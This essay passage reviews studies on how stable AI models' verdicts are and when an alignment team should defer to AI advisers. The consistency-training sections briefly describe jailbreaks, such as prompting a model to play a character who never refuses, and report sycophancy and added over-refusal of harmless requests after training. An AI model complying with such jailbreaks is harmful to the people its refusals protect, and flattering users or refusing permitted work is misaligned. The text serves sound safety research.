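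In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) told models they were playing a choice game. One option gave a 50% chance of 20 points and otherwise nothing, for an expected value of 10 points. The other gave a fixed number of points for certain. The researchers varied the fixed amount from 5 to 15 points and asked about each of the eleven amounts 50 times. From the answers they estimated each model's *certainty equivalent*, the fixed amount at which it is indifferent between the two options.

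A model with a certainty equivalent of 7 is risk-averse, since it will take a sure 8 points over a gamble worth 10 on average. A risk-neutral model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 points and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10. If it picks the sure 10, its switching point is about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral.

The researchers tested fifteen OpenAI models, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes each. They varied the answer format, the order of the two options, whether the eleven amounts appeared together or separately, and whether the model had to explain its thinking before answering. Newer models were generally steadier, both when the same prompt was repeated and across these variations, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones of the same generation. The researchers can't explain a few exceptions around GPT-5.4.

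Newer models also came closer to risk neutrality. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a point of neutral.

The researchers also wrote 37 rewordings that kept the same information, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50% chance". Another 31 versions added a sentence that shouldn't affect a genuine preference, such as one saying that a financial adviser will review the answer. They ran these 68 versions on only four current models, so the trend across generations doesn't cover them. The table shows how many points the certainty equivalent varied by, so a higher number means a less stable model.

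| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording (37 versions) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence (31 versions) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

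The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but its figures show the opposite. Opus 5 has by far the largest spread in every row, measured as the standard deviation for the repeated prompt and as the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for everything else.

The zeros for the other models are slightly weaker evidence of stability than they appear. The rows for wording and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have switched at a different amount on about seven of the 37 rewordings and still scored zero. The gamble is also an easy test for a model that calculates, because one option has the higher expected value at ten of the eleven amounts.

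### Stability from applying a single rule

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected value, which stays the same however the question is phrased. The older models' behaviour partly supports this. They came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the amounts together and when they had to reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

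To test the idea further, the researchers used short realistic scenarios in which models often declined the option with the higher expected value. Some of these verdicts were very stable, though all of them should have been unstable if calculation were the only source of stability. When the prompt specified a definite consequence of a bad result, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, rewording moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06, on a scale where the gamble's two outcomes are 0 and 1. In three scenarios where a bad result just meant less of something, such as revenue or trips, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24.

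The researchers tentatively suggest that stability depends on whether the scenario lets the model settle on one rule, whichever rule that is. "Never let the bridge close" works as well as "maximise the expected value". If the prompt leaves open whether to maximise a quantity or to be careful with it, the model has to decide again in each reply, and small changes can lead it to decide differently.

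Some of this instability may be reasonable. In the vignette on agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding "your goal is to maximize X" to the prompt. The original prompt left the goal open, so a good adviser might well change their recommendation once they were given one.

The alignment team's question, "Which experiment should we run next?", has the same gap, because the team hasn't specified whether to favour the cheaper experiment, the more informative one or the one more relevant to safety. If Mikaelson and colleagues are right, the system's verdicts should vary less once the team states its priorities in the prompt. Nobody has tested this on research choices, but the team could easily do so. If the verdicts did vary less, the earlier variation would have come more from an unclear question than from a lack of judgment about the experiments.

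### What the newer models ignore

A model can also become more stable by giving less weight to the details of a scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and had two other models classify the explanations in the replies. Most of the older models calculated the expected value correctly even when the scenario's details led them to choose against it. In all seven families, the newer model was more likely to choose the higher expected value without discussing the scenario. For the GPT models, the share of higher-expected-value choices made without discussing the scenario rose from 35% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations may not show how a model decides, but the choices also became less sensitive to the scenario. Its details moved GPT-4o's switching point in 10 of the conditions tested, and GPT-5.6's in only one.

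Whether this is an improvement depends on the scenario. In one vignette, a pension fund for teachers can choose between a guaranteed return of about 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. In the reply that the paper prints, Claude Opus 5 noted that the risky fund had the higher expected return but chose the safe one, because the fund has fixed obligations to people who can't make up a shortfall late in life. Another vignette asked models how much freedom from human review they should accept. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated the number of unreviewed decisions as a quantity to maximise, while Opus 5 argued against doing so. A team choosing between experiments would probably want an adviser that notices such considerations, even if its views were somewhat less stable.

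That doesn't excuse Opus 5's results on the plain gamble, which had no scenario to consider. Swapping the options still moved its switching point by almost a point. But Opus 5 was the most stable of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on Lopez-Sola and colleagues' worldview questions. Their study switched off extended reasoning, while this study left it at the default, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a stability ranking on one subject can't be assumed to hold on another.

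Two other results suggest that models aren't generally moving towards stable calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average but showed a risk premium of roughly 8% when they were worth $10 million, so it doesn't always maximise expected value. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer many of the questions. In the vignette on autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 never refused, so by this measure its successor was much more sensitive to order.

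### Studies that dispute the trend

The effect of model size has the broadest support. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, describes a comparison of three versions of Flan-PaLM that had the same training but ranged from 8 to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions gave more reliable personality scores. This is better evidence about size than a comparison of commercial models, which usually differ in training too.

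In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from similar results. They gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-weight models, putting the questions in 250 different orders and paraphrasing each question 100 times. (They added a few other models, including two Claude models, to test reasoning.) Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The researchers infer that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

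A model would produce a standard deviation of 0.3 by answering "agree" 90% of the time and "strongly agree" the other 10%. That falls short of perfect stability, but it is hardly evidence of a basic flaw in the architecture. The main experiments also asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, so changing their order changed which answers the model had already given when it reached each one. The variation therefore comes from the earlier conversation as well as the order, and seeing earlier answers could increase it a great deal in small models.

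Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, report that newer versions of models are less consistent than older ones. They asked ten models about 20 subjects, including free speech, surrogacy and AI regulation, and repeated every question five times. Answers ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, with refusals treated separately. Their measure of sampling stability is

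reliability = 1 − (average distance between two answers to the same question ÷ 2)

The newer models did as well as the older ones or better on this measure. DeepSeek rose from 0.89 to 0.91 between versions 2.5 and 3, IBM's Granite rose by the same amount between versions 3 and 3.2, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both scored 0.92. A score of 0.92 means two answers differed by about a third of a step on average.

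The decline in newer versions was mostly in a different measure, *topical consistency*, which compares answers to different questions on the same subject. It equals 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers across those questions. A model that scores 0.5 on half the questions about free speech and −0.5 on the rest has a topical consistency of 0.5. If it held the same opinions twice as strongly, with answers of 1 and −1, its topical consistency would be 0, while a model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect 1. The measure therefore penalises strong opinions, and in the study topical consistency and opinion strength were almost perfectly inversely related. Topical consistency is also closer to coherence than to stability. The decline didn't appear in every comparison either. When models answered directly, GPT-4o had a higher topical consistency than GPT-4 Turbo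 (0.54 against 0.50).

In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asked models about issues that divide people in the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Models had to place themselves on a five-point scale between two policies, each normal in at least one developed country. Both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral and often gave incoherent answers, but when they did take a side, they agreed with each other remarkably often. Nikolaev notes that earlier studies found more identifiable viewpoints in larger models, but that this might not hold under other experimental conditions.

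These issues may be harder for models than the familiar political questions in most surveys. On a general question about left and right, a model can repeat whichever position dominates its training text. On nuclear power, people who otherwise agree make good arguments on both sides, so the training text offers no obvious default. Contested research questions are more like nuclear power than like the gamble, so a model may not have stable views on them just because it is large or new.

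### Why reasoning can reduce stability

The studies' results on reasoning also seem to conflict. Reasoning brought older models closer to a single answer on the gamble. But in Kour and colleagues' survey, asking models to reason first lowered the reliability of nine out of ten, usually by 0.01 to 0.04. Asking them to reflect on their answer and reconsider lowered it further for most, and the small LLaMA 3.2 3B dropped from 0.92 to 0.82.

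Tosato and colleagues found the same with reasoning models. On personality questions, the reasoning versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude varied more than the ordinary versions, and the open-weight GPT-OSS models varied more when set to reason harder. In most of these comparisons, reasoning also raised the probability the models gave to the answers they chose. Both results make sense if each chain of reasoning leads firmly to one answer but different chains lead to different answers.

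The type of question probably explains most of the disagreement. Reasoning about a gamble leads to the same calculation every time, but asking whether surrogacy contracts should be binding raises considerations that support different answers, and each reply may start with a different one. A choice between two experiments is usually like the surrogacy question, unless the team can reduce it to numbers.

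The models differ too. Kour and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and early 2025 and prompted them to reason, while the newest models Tosato and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its contemporaries. Neither study can show whether the 2026 models are still unstable on opinions, and Mikaelson and colleagues' results can't either, because they are about gambles.

### The effect of ordinary training

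Training after the initial learning from text also affects stability. In Kandlinger and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning halved the variance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a mixed result from Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Models trained with human feedback reacted less to rewordings known to bias people, but more to other changes that shouldn't matter.

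Training that improves a model's answers in general can make it more stable in one respect and less stable in another, so some developers have tried to train for stability directly.

### Training a model to ignore additions to the prompt

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt the same way when irrelevant text is added to it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it on sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user, and a jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a harmful request, for example by asking it to play a character who never refuses.

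Suppose a developer wants to stop the user's preference from affecting the alignment team's system. With the simpler method, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the developer would take four steps:

1. Ask the plain question, "Which experiment should we run next?", and save the model's reply.
2. Add the irrelevant text to the prompt, such as "I like Experiment B, but what do you think?"
3. Train the model to produce the saved reply when it receives the longer prompt.
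4. Repeat this for many questions.

No one has to write a model answer, because the model supplies its own. That also saves developers from training on old replies by weaker models. The other method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), works on the model's internal activity instead of its text. It penalises the distance between the activity that the two prompts produce:

loss = average over layers and words of (activity with the addition − original activity without it)²

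The average covers only the part of the prompt after the addition, where the two versions match word for word.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 2 2B, for example, avoided a user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after ACT. Neither method reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and some models improved slightly. BCT was much better than ACT against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

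The main side effect was that Gemini refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered about 76% of them after BCT and 88% after ACT, but ACT blocked far fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would help. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of the prompt, and that their tests may have missed this.

### Whether the training blocks good advice

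*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) looked for this kind of damage. It applied BCT, ACT and two related methods to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions that came with a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". Earlier tests of the four methods had used only wrong suggestions. This paper also tested correct ones, on questions the model got wrong without a suggestion.

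All four methods reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions, but they reduced how often the models followed correct ones by about as much. When the suggestion came before the answer options, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues cite other work in which two larger reasoning models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the right answer, and in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting helpful persuasion.

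How much of this is a fault is debatable. Only 20% of the suggestions in the training data were correct, while a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, such suggestions deserve no weight, and the wording "I believe the answer is B" doesn't help a model tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Gupta and colleagues tried accounting for whether the suggestion was correct when choosing BCT's training targets, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

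The training becomes harmful if the model also learns to discount sources that deserve trust. If someone gives good reasons for favouring Experiment B, a model that has learned to ignore opinions might ignore the reasons too. Gupta and colleagues' main comparison used suggestions without reasons, so it doesn't settle this, but they cite two studies that found that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at revising an answer for good reasons.

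The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. During training, every suggestion came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and Llama followed them more after BCT than before. The researchers also found a few components inside the models through which suggestions affect the answer. Resetting those components corrected 60% to 91% of the mistakes that suggestions still caused after training, so the trained models were still using them. Such a model would pass a stability test that resembled its training but fail one that put the user's remark in a different place.

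One of the methods rewards a model for choosing the suggested letter no more often than it would without the suggestion. It seemed to make Gemma very resistant to suggestions, but Gemma had started to answer D on 54% of plain questions. A model that answers D whatever the user says looks stable whenever the user suggests A, B or C. Once the researchers corrected for this, much of the method's apparent advantage disappeared.

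### Whether the training fixes errors in place

Consistency training assumes that the model's reply to the plain prompt is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they therefore kept only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. For factual questions, the saved reply is sometimes wrong, in which case the training teaches the model to repeat its error even when corrected. In Gupta and colleagues' data, 239 of the training questions came with a correct suggestion. Gemma's own answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of them, so BCT taught Gemma to keep its wrong answer on those questions.

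Developers can filter out such cases when they have an answer key, but open research questions have none. If the team's system wrongly assumes that planted goals behave like natural ones, its plain reply recommends Experiment A for a bad reason. Consistency training would then teach it to keep recommending A when a user objects, even when the objection is well founded, unless the developer had left such objections out of the training data.

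For some kinds of instability, there is no plain prompt whose reply the system can be trained to copy. For example, a prompt that compares two experiments has to list one first. If a system favours the first option and the developer treats the prompt with A first as the plain one, training will make the system recommend A in both orders. It would then pass the swap test, which was the best indicator of accuracy among AI graders, even though it prefers A only because A came first in the prompt the developer chose. Training the system to copy the average of its replies to both orders would avoid this.

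### Whether stability still means anything after training

The model in the earlier example knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-option questions, is mistaken about 20 and guesses on 20, so its steady answers are right more often than its guesses. If a developer rewards the model for always giving the same answer, and it picks one answer to each of the 20 guessed questions and sticks to it, about half of those picks will be right and its accuracy will still be about 70%. But all 100 answers will now be steady, so the user can no longer tell which ones are guesses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it.

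Consistency training needn't go this far. If the system recommends A in 70% of plain conversations, about 70% of its saved replies will recommend A, and ideally it will learn to recommend A at the same rate when the user states a preference. The training would then remove the user's influence, but replies would still vary under resampling and show the system's uncertainty. In practice, training may also reduce this variation, since Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT makes replies less varied.

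How much information is lost therefore depends on what the developer trained. If the developer trained the model not to defer to users' opinions, a stable answer under pushback is little evidence that the answer is well founded. Stability under changes that the training did not cover can still be informative, as can coherence between answers to different questions. Outside users seldom know which changes the training covered, so a team should test changes that a developer is unlikely to have thought of, such as moving a remark to a different place in the prompt. It should also test changes that ought to alter the answer, because a model that has only learned to keep its answer will ignore those too.

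## Choosing between a stable but wrong adviser and an unstable one

The alignment team may have to choose between two equally accurate AI systems, one that always gives the same verdict on a question and one that sometimes changes its verdict. If the team asks each question only once, it has no reason to prefer either system. The benefit of asking again depends on how each system's errors are distributed, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

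### Three advisers that are right 70% of the time

Consider three advisers that answer questions with two options, where either option is equally likely to be right:

- The *steady adviser* is right on 70% of questions and wrong on 30%, and it always repeats its answer.
- The *noisy adviser* has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and each reply is independent of the others.
- The *uneven adviser* is always right on half of the questions. On the other half, each reply has a 40% chance of being right, so its overall accuracy is also 70% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4).

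Majority voting helps only the noisy adviser. Three votes raise its accuracy to 78.4% (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and 11 votes raise it to 92.2%. The steady adviser gives the same answer every time, so voting doesn't change its accuracy. Voting makes the uneven adviser worse, because the wrong answer usually wins on the hard questions. With enough votes, it gets all the hard questions wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to 50%.

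The team could instead ask five times and accept only unanimous answers. On a hard question, the uneven adviser's five replies all agree on the right answer 1.0% of the time (0.4⁵) and on the wrong one 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). It therefore gives unanimous answers on 54.4% of all questions, and right ones on 50.5%:

accuracy when unanimous = 0.505 ÷ 0.544 = 92.9%

| Adviser | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Unlimited votes | Accuracy when five replies agree | Share of questions where five agree |
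|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Noisy | 78.4% | 92.2% | 100% | 98.6% | 17.1% |
| Uneven | 67.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 92.9% | 54.4% |

The same split can therefore mean opposite things, depending on the adviser. Suppose an adviser recommends Experiment A in seven replies out of ten. This can't be the steady adviser, which always gives the same answer. If it is the noisy adviser, the probability that A is the better experiment is 97%, because the odds are 7 to 3 raised to the power of the four-vote margin. If it is the uneven adviser, the question must be one of the hard ones, and the probability is only 16%.

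The team can't always tell from the replies alone which kind of adviser it has. If the uneven adviser were right 60% of the time on hard questions instead of 40%, its replies would split the same way, but unlimited voting would raise its accuracy to 100%. The team can only learn whether the majority tends to be right by using questions with known answers. Real systems mix all three kinds, and the small gains from voting among the AI graders discussed earlier suggest that many of the graders' errors are steady.

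### The case for stable errors

A stable error can be easier to correct. Suppose two systems estimate how many weeks an experiment will take, and the team averages several replies from each:

average squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of replies

The first system always underestimates how long an experiment will take by six weeks, so its average squared error is 36 however often the team asks. The second is right on average, but its estimates have a standard deviation of six weeks, so its average squared error is 36 with one reply and 4 when the team averages nine. With repeated replies, the first system looks worse until the team compares its past estimates with how long the experiments took and starts adding six weeks, which removes the error completely. In practice, the bias would vary between projects and the correction would be rougher.

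Mistaken recommendations can also have a common cause. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 30 are wrong because it assumes that planted goals behave like natural ones. If the team thoroughly checks five recommendations chosen at random, it has an 84% chance of including at least one of the 30. Once the team traces that error to the assumption, it can review every other recommendation that depends on the assumption. If the 30 errors had unrelated causes, the team would find 1.5 of them on average and learn nothing about the rest.

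Stability also makes it harder to get a preferred answer by asking repeatedly. If a system recommends Experiment B in 30% of replies, someone who wants B and is willing to ask five times has an 83% chance of getting it at least once. They needn't be dishonest, since they may just blame the prompt after an unwelcome answer and stop after a welcome one. A system that is stable under both resampling and rewording prevents this. But if it has a stable bias towards proposals with a certain feature, anyone who learns of the bias can add that feature to their own proposal.

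The team can get much of this protection from an unstable system by fixing the prompts and the number of replies in advance, then saving the result for everyone to use. But the saved mistakes still have no common cause, so finding one mistake doesn't help the team find the others. The one advantage of a stable system that the team can't copy by changing its procedure is that its mistakes are easier to correct, because they share a cause.

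### The case for unstable ones

Variation can warn a user that the system doesn't know the answer, and a system that never varied would not give that warning. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that AI systems lack some of the signs of failure that people notice in human experts, such as hesitation and self-doubt. He also worries that a system's good record will make users assume it has already considered the reasons they have themselves. He doesn't propose repeated questioning as a remedy, but a split among ten replies to the same question could partly replace hesitation as a warning sign.

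Instability matters more when many copies of a system make decisions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers projects in which thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies work in parallel for months. If they all make the same mistake about which research matters, none of them will work on the alternative.

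Suppose 11 laboratories face the same choice and each consults its own copy of an adviser. With either adviser, 3.3 laboratories get the wrong answer on average. But the steady adviser's copies are all wrong 30% of the time, while a majority of the noisy adviser's copies are wrong only 8% of the time. If the field does well whenever most laboratories choose well, the noisy adviser is much safer.

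The ranking reverses if a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster, for example when any one of the laboratories could release a dangerous model. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the noisy adviser's 11 copies makes the mistake, compared with 30% for the steady adviser. Diversity therefore makes it more likely that at least one copy is wrong, even though it makes it less likely that they all are.

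### Stability under irrelevant changes, with responsiveness to evidence

Both cases so far leave out why a verdict changes. A third position is that a good adviser should pass the earlier test for a view by ignoring irrelevant changes and responding to evidence. Such an adviser keeps people from shopping for answers but still lets them correct its mistakes with evidence.

Suppose two systems are each 90% confident that Experiment A is better than Experiment B, although B is better. At this point they look equally stable and equally wrong. Then a series of independent pilot studies, each of a kind that is right 75% of the time, favours B. A system that follows Bayes' rule divides its odds on A by three after each study, so they fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 3, and it recommends B after the third study. A system that updates too little, dividing its odds by only 1.2 each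 time, needs 13 studies to recommend B.

Redwood Research is optimistic that developers can train AI systems to update by the right amount across many domains, which it expects would remove many biases. Such training seems easiest for forecasts, where the outcome eventually shows how far the system should have moved. It is much harder for conceptual research, where the only available feedback may come from a person who shares the system's mistake. Training that rewards only stability can teach a system to ignore good objections along with irrelevant remarks.

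An adviser that meets this standard can still be wrong. It might respond properly to every study it is shown and still rely on an assumption that nobody has thought to question. But the standard is better than stability or instability alone, because it lets the team correct the adviser on questions where the team has no known answers to check against.

### Deferring to an adviser that doubts itself

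An adviser may also express doubt within a single reply. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when someone should defer to a *modest* expert, one that isn't certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. Under a popular principle called Reflection, people should adopt an expert's probabilities as soon as they learn them, but this fails for modest experts. If a system is only 70% confident that its probabilities are the expert ones, a person who supposes that they are must be 100% confident of it, so can't also adopt the system's 70%.

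Dorst and colleagues suggest that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. They prove this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on any reasonable measure.

One of their examples can be adapted to the team's choice. Suppose the expert gives a probability of 0.7 that Experiment A is better if it is better, and 0.4 if it isn't, but doesn't know which of these probabilities is right. The team starts at 0.5. If a decision requires at least 60% confidence in A, the team alone would never choose A, and if it requires only 45%, the team alone would always choose A. In both cases, the expert would choose A exactly when it is better. For thresholds below 40% or above 70%, the team and the expert make the same choice. The team therefore never does worse by deferring, even though the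 expert is never very confident.

Another of their examples is an *anti-expert*, which gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever possibility is true. It would lose every even bet, so a team that gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 shouldn't let it decide. But a team that knew this could learn the truth by concluding the opposite of what the anti-expert says. So a stably wrong adviser can be very informative without deserving deference, as long as the team knows it is wrong.

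Each of these experts has a single set of opinions that includes some uncertainty, so applying the account to verdicts that change between conversations is an inference. A system might answer "60% for A" every time, or it might answer "certainly A" in six conversations and "certainly B" in four. In the second case, the team can treat a whole procedure as the expert, such as a majority vote of 11 replies, and ask whether it would rather let that procedure decide.

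The better adviser can depend on the decision. Suppose the unstable adviser is right in 70% of its replies, and a choice gains 1 point if the advice is right and loses 9 if it is wrong. Acting on one reply loses 2 points on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9), but acting on the majority of 11 replies gains about 0.2. A team might sensibly act on a single reply when an error would do little harm, but not when it would do serious harm.

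People also defer on some subjects and not others. *Local Trust*, a post based on the same work, gives the example of a weather service whose forecasts should guide whether someone takes an umbrella but not what they believe a company's share price will be in ten years. Similarly, a system's record of finding bugs in code gives the team little reason to defer to it about which experiment to run.

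### How much of its own judgment the team should keep

Lange thinks a team should still consider its own reasons when an AI adviser is more accurate than the team. He favors a *total evidence* view, in which the system's output is a weighty reason to be combined with the others, and rejects *AI preemptionism*, the view that the output replaces the user's own reasons.

Under his account, users should still defer by default to a system whose reliability has been demonstrated, unless the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably didn't consider.

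Considering its own opinion alongside the adviser's may change a team's choices little, but it can greatly change how confident the team should be in them. Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time and the team 60%, independently. When they disagree, the adviser is right 61% of the time (0.28 ÷ 0.46), so the team should usually follow it. When they agree, they are right 78% of the time (0.42 ÷ 0.54). If the team ignored its own opinion and always followed the adviser, it would make the same choices but wouldn't know which ones to check first.

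Lange discusses stability only in passing. He mentions reproducible outputs as part of the appeal of preemptionism and notes that language models' answers can vary with the position of the options. His four reasons to withhold deference include recurring error but not random variation. Read literally, his rule therefore gives more reason to withhold deference from a stably wrong adviser than from an unstable one. Conflicting replies from an unstable adviser do resemble a disagreement between comparable authorities, but the team could settle the conflict by asking the adviser more times.

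He thinks few current systems easily meet his requirements for deference. A demonstrated record is especially hard to establish for research priorities, because the team rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen the other experiment. His account also requires people to keep enough expertise to notice when a system goes wrong. This matters most with a stable adviser, because its errors are easy to correct only if somebody can still find one.

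### Research that nobody can easily check

Redwood Research is mainly concerned with full deference, where AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy. It also discusses deferring on some tasks while people keep control of others, which is closer to the alignment team's situation. In both cases the hardest work is conceptual. People could need many months or years to check a project that would take them several years to do themselves, because understanding the argument is nearly as much work as producing it.

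This weakens the case for a stable but wrong adviser where the team most needs advice. The team can correct a hidden assumption everywhere only after someone finds it, and the team may be unable to do five thorough checks. It also weakens the case for voting, because without known answers the team can't tell whether the majority is usually right. The advantage of instability that holds up best is the warning a split gives, because the team can notice a split without knowing the right answer.

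Redwood Research argues that AI systems with judgment comparable to that of thoughtful safety researchers would probably be good enough, even though those researchers disagree strongly with each other. Poor judgment within that range might make the work several times slower, but the systems could pursue many strategies in parallel and settle some disagreements by experiment. If this is right, a stable but mistaken view of research priorities may delay research considerably without being disastrous. The argument is weaker for mistakes that also affect which experiments the systems think are worth running, because the systems might never gather the evidence that would correct those mistakes.

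Noise scatters a system's errors around a fixed average, whereas drift moves that average over time. Ten replies on Monday could agree with each other, as could ten on Friday, even though the system's view had changed in between for no good reason. Redwood Research wants to minimise drift and have AI systems monitor each other for it. It is especially concerned about drift that affects many copies in the same way or spreads between them, and about echo chambers that stop the systems from revising their views.

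The alignment team could check for drift by asking its working system the same earlier question every week, along with any new evidence. With 100 replies each time, a fall in the share answering A from 0.7 to 0.5 would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If fresh copies that haven't seen the working notes still give the old answer, the team can look in the notes for a reason that justifies the change.

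Redwood Research's essay also suggests combining different ways of reasoning, including different human perspectives, and letting people choose the weights. This goes further than voting among ten replies to one prompt. The team might have one copy reason from the results of similar experiments, another from a theory of how hidden goals form, and a third from the assumption that planted goals are misleading. Voting among the three helps only if they don't all rely on the same mistaken premise.

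Redwood Research proposes choosing the weights by testing what each way of reasoning would have predicted in past situations. AI systems make this easier because developers can limit the information available to a copy and rerun it, which they can't do with a person. But success at predicting past machine-learning results might not carry over to judging which research agenda is most promising.

### Stakes, reversibility and the cost of checking

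How accurate an adviser needs to be depends on what the team gains if the verdict is right and loses if it is wrong, compared with not acting:

required accuracy = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

The team can act on a single reply from any of the three advisers if the possible loss is less than 2.3 times the possible gain. That limit rises to 11.8 times for the majority answer among 11 replies from the noisy adviser, and to 13 times for five unanimous replies from the uneven one. Asking the steady adviser repeatedly doesn't raise the limit, so the team needs evidence from elsewhere if the ratio of loss to gain is higher.

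The team can use the same numbers to decide how much to spend on checking the advice. Suppose running the worse experiment would waste $20,000 and a check would always reveal the better one. With the steady adviser, the check is worth up to $6,000 (0.3 × $20,000). After 11 votes from the noisy adviser, it is worth up to about $1,560. If the team could notice a bad choice early and switch after losing $4,000, these values would fall to $1,200 and about $310. A real check would be worth less because it would sometimes be wrong.

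For frequent decisions whose results come back quickly, a stable adviser is often the better choice, because the team can learn its biases and correct for them, and the mistakes made along the way do little harm. For a single decision whose answer can't be checked, the team can't learn these biases. An unstable adviser is then preferable if its individual replies are as accurate as the stable adviser's, provided that the team investigates when the replies disagree instead of choosing the verdict it likes.

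Neither kind of adviser should settle a decision that could cause irreversible harm. Redwood Research observes that some actions, such as building more capable AI systems, are too dangerous to use as tests of a system's judgment. It also argues that developers shouldn't wait much longer to defer to AI systems because of failures they are confident they would detect before serious harm. By that reasoning, verdicts that visibly differ are a smaller obstacle to deference than an error every copy shares, because ten more replies will reveal the disagreement but may never reveal the error.

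### Tests to run before deferring on a question

The following order puts cheap tests before expensive ones. The numbers of replies are suggestions for a choice between two experiments.

1. *Set the standard.* Estimate the gain and the loss, and calculate the required accuracy. Write down the team's own answer and reasons before anyone sees the system's, so that its verdict doesn't shape them.
2. *Fix the procedure.* State the team's priorities in the prompt, and decide in advance how many replies to collect and how to interpret them. Ask an open question before forcing a choice.
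3. *Swap the options.* Collect five replies with Experiment A first and five with B first, and ask for the name of the experiment. If the verdict follows the order, the team has learned nothing about the experiments. If the replies are mixed in both orders, treat the question as uncertain and don't defer on the basis of a majority unless step 7 shows that majorities are usually right.
4. *Change the wording and the conversation.* Try three fair paraphrases, then add a remark that the team prefers the other experiment. About 24 replies will reveal large effects.
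5. *Add evidence that should matter.* Tell the system that another laboratory has already run its preferred experiment and published the results. If it makes the same recommendation without a good reason, its stability is no reason to trust it.
6. *Look for shared premises.* List the claims that all the replies depend on, and ask again with each assumed to be false.
7. *Test similar questions with known answers.* Past experiments can work if their results were not in the training data. Redwood Research suggests using unpublished conceptual research, which could show whether a system reaches or improves on its findings. Compare accuracy on unanimous and split verdicts separately. Even 20 right answers out of 20 show only that the true rate is probably above 86%, and it takes 36 out of 36 to show that it is probably above 92%.
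8. *Get outside evidence.* Ask a system from another developer and a person who is likely to disagree, and show them the premises from step 6. If the decision still depends on a doubtful premise, test that premise when the value of doing so exceeds its cost.

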